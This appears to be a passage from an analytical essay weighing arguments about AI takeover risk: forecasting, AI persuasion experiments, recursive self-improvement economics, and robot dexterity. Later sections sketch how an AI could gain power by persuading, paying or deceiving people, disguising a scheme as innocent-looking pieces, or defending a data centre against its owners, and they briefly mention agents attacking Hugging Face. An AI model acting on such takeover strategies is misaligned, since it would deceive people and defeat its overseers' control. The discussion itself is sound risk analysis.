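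Forecasting could certainly improve on the ordinary human level. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. The best forecasters may be near the limit of what can be predicted on some questions, possibly because of chaos, but it would be surprising if the best humans had reached the limit on every kind of question.

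An AI trying to gain power would also need to predict what would follow from each action it might take, whereas tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A four-month cup also doesn't test forecasts several years ahead.

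Forecasting can at least make money. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so the example was selected for being extreme. Another company's AI had made 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. Someone has to take the other side of each bet, and large bets move the price against the person making them, so even a perfect forecaster couldn't keep multiplying its money at the developer's rate for long.

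### Persuasion

An AI without a body or money could persuade people to act for it and give it money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win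 up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. No individual human's estimated persuasiveness was above the AI's average.

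The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

This result bears on the argument between Davis and MIRI. The AI's advantage came from producing text quickly, which is the kind of advantage Davis thought merely saved time. But saving time mattered here, because participants would wait only so long for a debater to type 300 words, and it gave the AI an advantage of about four points. Word for word, the AI was no more persuasive than an expert, so the experiment gives no sign of the superhuman psychological insight that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. Such insight may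 not be able to go far beyond the human level, or these models may not have had it yet.

The study also contains a hint of diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, against 12 for the slowed version, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across both humans and AI. But the relationship was logarithmic. Tripling the number of claims added about four points, so adding another four would take more than 100 claims in a 14-minute chat, assuming the pattern held that far and people could read that many. Worryingly, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number.

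In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The skill of professional fundraisers is clearly not the upper limit of persuasion, at least in text.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people responded to a new request for donations.

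An AI that needed only one immediate favour wouldn't need a lasting effect, and it could hold a very large number of conversations at once. It would still have to reach people, and most people, unlike these paid participants, don't volunteer for long chats with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, so access to an audience is another complementary input.

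Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion survives too, because it concerned people acting against their own interests. In their essay, they had objected to earlier experiments on these grounds, because people often give to charity of their own accord. An AI that needed a laboratory worker to run a suspicious experiment would be asking that person to risk their job and perhaps prison. People's willingness to give away part of a £1 bonus is very weak evidence of how many would agree to that.

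## Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI research could also have diminishing returns, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If each step in Good's chain of machines that design their successors takes much more work than the one before, progress could become very slow even with machines doing all the work.

### The assumption behind the explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers named Good's assumption the "proportionality thesis" in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a gain of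 only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains would compound to no more than about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

Yudkowsky took up the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the key unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He looked for evidence in chess programs, computer chips and human evolution. Natural selection got from ape-like brains to human ones in a few million years, a short time for evolution, so he doubted that better brains become steeply harder to find. But that evidence stops at the human level, and the argument is about intelligence above it. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the matter. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that people could test the curves against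 history and rule some out.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is surprisingly thin. According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of his paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", he considers the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time extraordinary, and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad expects ideas to get harder to find in AI, as they have elsewhere. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Even a small decline in productivity matters if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since one component that can't speed up is enough to hold back the rest. He expects physical limits too, since the best transistors are already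 about ten atoms across.

His most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-millionfold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains.

This last point depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, and a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad can fairly answer that people who predict an explosion should say which measure of intelligence they mean, and most haven't.

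Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thought a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that Turing may have been better at designing things without being more intelligent than his colleagues. Both objections are good and leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

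One reader of the summary replied that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty. Simple algebra shows that this is correct. The reader also pointed out that, by some estimates, world economic growth has accelerated over the long run, so further acceleration is less extraordinary than Thorstad supposes.

### A race between effort and difficulty

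Economists often use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is AI capability and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

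Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes a year. With a fixed number of human researchers, the second doubling takes two years, the third takes four, and the tenth takes 512. This is the future Thorstad has in mind. But if AI systems do the research, *R* rises along with *A*. Suppose it rises in proportion. Then *A* can replace *R* in the formula, apart from a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

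Progress now accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Small differences between them have large effects over ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as capable.

| λ, with β = 1 | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |

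Only the difference between the two exponents matters, so a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.4 would also give the first row. Mathematically, that row reaches infinity after 7.7 years. This is impossible in reality, so λ would have to fall or β rise at some point, and the model doesn't predict when.

### Nine economists put in the numbers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI research is on the accelerating side of the line. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. They don't assume that research effort rises in proportion to AI's quality. They break the feedback into three links and look for data on each:

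1. *From research effort to better algorithms.* By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. In the model above, this means that λ and β are about equal.
2. *From better algorithms to more capable models.* A threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.
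3. *From more capable models to more research effort.* Here there is almost no direct evidence.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if those 7 points lead to roughly three times as much research effort, because a threefold gain in algorithms has needed a threefold increase in effort. Each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

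Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. In Anthropic's own survey, staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times, which would reduce the gain to just under 3 per cent a point.

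The strength of the feedback is the product of the three links, and it has to exceed 1 to sustain an acceleration. The feedback looks too weak for that. But this result depends heavily on the first link, and the economists also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year if one counts every stage of building a model.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | Strength if AI makes staff 1.55 times as productive |
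|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.37 |

One of the four combinations is over the line, but it is probably the least likely, since it uses the highest figure for both quantities and assumes that research effort still only triples each year. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose". They also expect the third link to strengthen, because better models have lately been adding more to research than earlier ones did. The figure for the past few months could therefore be higher than the average since February 2025.

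Feedback with a strength below 1 can still make a large difference. At 0.5, every 1 per cent of progress leads to another 0.5 per cent, which leads to another 0.25, and the total approaches 2 per cent. AI would then double the pace of AI research without accelerating it further, provided that staff and computing power kept growing as before. So a doubled pace alone is not evidence of an explosion.

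### Computing power for experiments

The simple model has only one kind of research effort, but AI research needs computers as well as ideas. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing on the final training of its models. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training that the public never saw. If the company had a million AI systems doing research but no more chips, most of those systems would have to wait to run their experiments. They would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for the experiments.

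This is the problem of complementary inputs again, and how serious it is depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. A central difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are good enough, clever researchers can run many of them on the same chips, but cleverness helps much less if only near-full-size experiments reveal what works.

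Hans Gundlach and colleagues found another possible limit in 2025. They estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *T* is the computing power used for training:

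capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until somebody buys more chips. The economists add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models simply because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that the evaluators saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data. They weren't confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds about the obstacles several times during the work. The assessment also describes a company that keeps getting more chips. The skeptics have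 in mind a fixed supply of chips, and nobody has observed very capable AI researchers working under that limit.

### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on automation. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest level on the company's six-level scale, at which the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached that level or higher, but none of it was fully autonomous.

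To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Instances of Claude then studied how the company does each kind of task, and other instances rated the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Because Claude was rating its own work, the exact share deserves little trust, but the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be explained by the rating method alone.

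Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't show how much the work has sped up. If Claude did 26 per cent of it instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, then by Amdahl's law the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the constraint now that Claude writes so much of it. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, its agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so faster agents would spend an even larger share of it waiting.

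OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. The company reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. Companies rarely spend that much on something useless, but spending doesn't measure research output.

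The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied coding outside the AI laboratories. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI research differs from ordinary software development because a small team can use a better algorithm at once, without having to find customers. But the study is still a good reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of progress.

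AI agents have also done worse when nobody guides them. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced version, and they made only small contributions.

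Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. It picks those quickly, and then a person with a ladder has to pick the rest. A taller robot reaches more apples, so we can't infer from one generation of models where the next will stop. But some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

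### Whether progress has got faster

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version, found that version less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that, in the private version, the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

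METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled covers only tasks with well-defined answers. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

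AI progress could speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have made that advance without much help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, and would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

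Despite Anthropic's redactions, this is the best available evidence against the view that difficulty always grows faster than effort. Some well-informed people had expected less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also concedes that the models Anthropic has released could reflect a single jump in ability with no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when one includes the unreleased models.

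Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number in informal polls, saying the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. If both figures were right, a twelvefold gain for each person would have produced only a twofold gain for the company, and something other than the staff's work would be holding the company back.

Forecasts for the next few years assume the feedback will get stronger. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. That would greatly strengthen the third link in the economists' chain. But research would still need chips, and an extrapolation can't show whether the hardest parts of research will be automated at the same rate as the rest.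 METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The claim that improvements get harder to find has been tested and has held up, since AI companies have needed roughly three times the research effort each year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. The claim that this will prevent AI from speeding up its own development has been weakened but not refuted, because it seems to have failed at one company, over one year, on tasks that are easy to check. Thorstad mainly doubted that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That doubt has not yet been tested, because nobody has automated AI research fully enough to do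 so.

If Thorstad is right, AI won't take over through an intelligence explosion, but it still could through steady progress. Even feedback too weak to cause an explosion could speed up progress and leave less time to prepare. If the pace doubled, ten years' worth of progress would take five, and regulators and safety researchers would have to work twice as fast to keep up.

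## Moravec's paradox and physical skill

If AI speeds up its own development, the gains may reach software long before they reach machines that handle objects. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

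The paradox suggests that a machine might outthink everyone and still be unable to do much in the physical world, which is an objection to the argument for AI risk. Rodney Brooks made a similar point in 2014 when he wrote that a dangerous machine would need hands or tools better than people's.

### Why easy things are hard for machines

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it badly. We notice the effort of long division but not the enormous amount of processing needed to pick up a cup. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared calculation to "little ripples on the surface of a deep, turbulent pool", and computers can calculate without the deeper processing.

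Moravec concluded that robots needed much faster computers, and he saw the gap in physical skill as temporary. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple two-camera vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was missing some theoretical breakthroughs. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should let machines sense and move roughly as well as reptiles. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough to match human intellect in the 2020s.

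Moravec was about right about computer chips. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 100 trillion instructions a second, and an expensive graphics card for video games now does about that many simple calculations. But robots haven't caught up. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, wrote that they still couldn't match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and robotics was widening. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that speakers at a conference that December said many humanoid robots still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

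So chip speed can't be the whole explanation. Roboticists also blame a lack of data, the consequences of mistakes, and poor hardware, and each leads to a different forecast.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Physical skill needs far more computation than reasoning does | Robots catch up as chips get faster |
| The internet is full of text but has almost no records of touch and force | Robots improve quickly at whatever people can record, and slowly at the rest |
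| A broken dish or an injured person costs more than a wrong sentence | Demonstrations come years before reliable service |
| Robot hands and touch sensors are crude | Better software helps little until the hands improve |

All four could be true at once. One way to test the hardware separately is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can make it do the job, the hardware is good enough and the problem is in the software. If a skilled operator fails too, the robot may need a better hand before better AI can help.

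### How robots learn to handle objects

Engineers used to program a robot's movements step by step, which works for welding the same car door thousands of times but not for folding a crumpled shirt. Newer systems learn, usually in several stages:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it has some idea of what a teapot is and what people do with one.
2. They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. It learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, which makes it a *vision-language-action model*.
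3. To teach it a new task, a person operates the robot remotely and repeats the task hundreds of times. The operator might wear a virtual-reality headset, or move a second robot arm that the first one copies. The model learns to imitate these demonstrations.
4. In some projects, the robot then practises alone and improves by reinforcement learning, which can make its movements faster and more reliable.

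The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next movement from what the robot senses now:

next movement = policy(camera images, joint positions, instruction)

Practice on real robots is slow and breaks things, so developers also use simulation. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, and varying the friction and weights gives the learned skill a better chance of working on a real machine. Simulation suits balancing and jumping because the simulator mostly has to model rigid limbs and the floor accurately. Cloth, wet sponges and peanut butter are much harder to simulate, which is probably one reason robots learned to do backflips before they learned to do laundry.

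### Fifteen household tasks

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of 15 chores such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected robots to need a year or more to do the hardest ones. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

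*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence adapted its vision-language-action model to each of several physical tasks, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. The company's robots went through a self-closing door, opened a lock, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out. On average, they succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. A model previously trained on text and images, but not on robot data, never succeeded when given the same task data and got only 9 per cent of the way on average.

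That comparison supports the data explanation, since earlier experience with other tasks made a large difference. Hardware also limited the robot. It couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

These results are demonstrations that the company ran and scored itself. Holson, who is outside the company, chose the tasks, which is better than usual, but for some of them the company used a fixed robot where he had intended a mobile one. An independent test would put the robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and have someone else score the attempts. Holson found the results "incredibly impressive" but warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

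The robots companies pay for have much simpler hands. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the other common type. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks writes that nobody has made them strong and durable enough for industrial work.

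### Brooks's case about touch

In the essay, Brooks criticized companies that hope to sell humanoids to replace human workers. He called the idea that this would happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he also has decades of experience building robots, including humanoids.

He accepts that machine learning has transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language. But he argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem, often using what they knew about human perception. Speech systems, for example, usually cut sound into short slices and sort it into frequency bands, a technique that came partly from telephone engineers who needed to know which parts of a voice listeners could do without. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. We can't record what a hand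 feels, store it and play it back to someone else.

People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

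The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train robots largely on video of people doing chores. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data, because video leaves out force and touch. He also doubts that robots should learn a policy, which maps each moment's sensations directly to a movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

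The match experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the woman did eventually light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand. So fingertip touch made her faster and more reliable, and a robot might partly make up for its absence in some other way. Brooks's account of the history of language models also weakens his argument somewhat. He admits that researchers had long expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well, and that the machines turned out not to need it.

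Physical Intelligence's robots are the best evidence against this objection so far. Holson had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. When he visited the company, he learned that its robots have no force sensors. A wrist camera records the rubber on the fingers bending and the bread squashing, and the model infers the force from the images. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. His change of mind is more persuasive because he works with Brooks, who had cited Holson's list of tasks as evidence of how far robots had to go.

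But the reply doesn't answer all of Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence's training relied on people operating robots, so its data included the robot's movements, which are missing from a video of somebody folding a shirt. A wrist camera also can't help much with finding keys at the bottom of a bag, which people do by touch. When readers challenged him, Brooks said that his claim was about learning from ordinary video alone, and he may well be right about that narrower claim. He said he had no objection to other kinds of sensor, and he praised a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove and records touch while the person works.

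Brooks also argues that walking robots become more dangerous as they get larger. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and he estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. He advises people to stay three metres away from full-sized walking robots, which conflicts with companies' hopes of selling them as carers for the elderly.

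### From demonstration to taxi service

Driverless taxis show how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a service. Waymo, which began as a Google project, had cars driving on roads in 2009. Holson points out that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024, though some passengers in Phoenix could a few years earlier.

Waymo has since grown rapidly. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to put California alone at about 357,000 a week in September. By late October the service covered 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). But Waymo is still small. Uber handles more than a million rides an hour, so it matches Waymo's weekly total from March in less than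 half an hour. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, as Hong (2026) notes in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

Driving helps to separate the explanations in the table, because the difficulty of building robot hands and the lack of touch data can't explain why self-driving cars took so long. A car's steering and brakes already worked in 2009, driving needs no delicate sense of touch, and cameras and other sensors can record most of what a driver uses. Some of the delay came from vision software, since deep learning did not transform image recognition until about 2012. Much of the rest came from the harm that driving mistakes can cause.

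Rare mistakes are also slow to measure. On its safety page, Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. The chance that a driver with that record would get through *m* million miles without such a crash is:

P(no serious crash) = e^(−0.21*m*)

This falls to 5 per cent at about 14 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about that far without a serious crash for it to be fairly confident that they were safer than human drivers. A small test fleet could take many years to drive 14 million miles, but Waymo's cars in California now cover that distance in less than six weeks.

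Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. The human figures exclude freeways, but Waymo publishes its data for others to check.

Even with that record, the cars handle some unusual situations badly. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had already paused its freeway rides, which it resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its taxis drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from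 its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that the data still show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often "can't understand context".

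The cars also still depend on people. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars that had stopped in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so calls for help rose in proportion to miles driven. Brooks complains that "self-driving" once meant a car that needed no further human input and now means only that nobody is in the driver's seat.

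### Whether an AI needs robots

The argument that clumsy robots will limit the power of AI assumes that an AI can affect the physical world only through robots. That is false at present, because people can also act on its behalf. Physical Intelligence notes that when a computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, a person had to move the pieces. That person added nothing to the program's playing strength.

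An AI that can pay, persuade or deceive people can get them to do physical tasks for it. It can also use machines that don't need dexterous hands. Software already controls machine tools, drones, power stations and the instruments in cloud laboratories. It also drives about 4,500 Waymo taxis, according to recall filings cited in FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026). Some attacks, such as the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, don't involve moving any objects.

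Useful physical work also does not always require human dexterity. Brooks describes how delivery companies and robot makers adapted to each other. Nobody could build a robot hand with human dexterity, so many parcels now come in soft packaging that suction cups can easily grip. An AI that could redesign products and buildings might avoid many of the tasks that are hard for robots, but it would need somebody to make the changes first.

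An AI that relied on people for physical work would also face limits. Physical Intelligence points out that an expert violinist's instructions give a student little more than a starting point, and the student still has to practise. The trial in which chatbots failed to turn beginners into competent virologists is consistent with this. For difficult work, an AI would have to find people who already had the skill, and there may not be many of them.

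The objection that robots are clumsy is much stronger against plans that people would not help with, that require secrecy, or that do without people altogether. Most people would refuse to release a deadly virus if they understood what they were doing, and if a scheme needs hundreds of skilled workers, any of them could report it. An AI could split the work into innocent-looking pieces, but some jobs are hard to disguise, such as defending a data centre against its owners. And if an AI killed everyone, no one would be left to repair its machines.

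### How long the delay might last

Moravec's 1988 observation has held up for nearly 40 years, but none of the explanations for it implies a permanent limit, so the paradox is best understood as a delay of unknown length. Chips get faster, people can collect more data and build better sensors, and the human hand shows that dexterity is physically possible.

Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away. He now says at least six, which means 2032 at the earliest. Brooks forecasts that profitable humanoids are more than ten years away, which means after 2035. They are predicting different things, and both give only a minimum, but their earliest dates are a few years apart.

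A lack of training data may not hold robots back for as long as it first seems. Holson says that each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Starting from nine hours of demonstrations for one task, the first step would take 90 hours, or about two working weeks for one operator. The second would take 900 hours, or more than five months, and the third 9,000 hours, or more than four years. But many operators can record demonstrations at once, so a thousand operators, each with a robot, could record 9,000 hours in nine hours. Every robot with the same body could then use the resulting policy. Physical Intelligence also expects new tasks to need less data as its general model improves.

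Designing and manufacturing a good robot hand would be harder to speed up in this way, because each version has to wear out or break before engineers know what to fix. Proving that a robot is safe around people also takes time, as it did with cars. But an AI that didn't care about injuries could skip that proof, just as it could skip drug trials.

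## Dependence on human labour and industry

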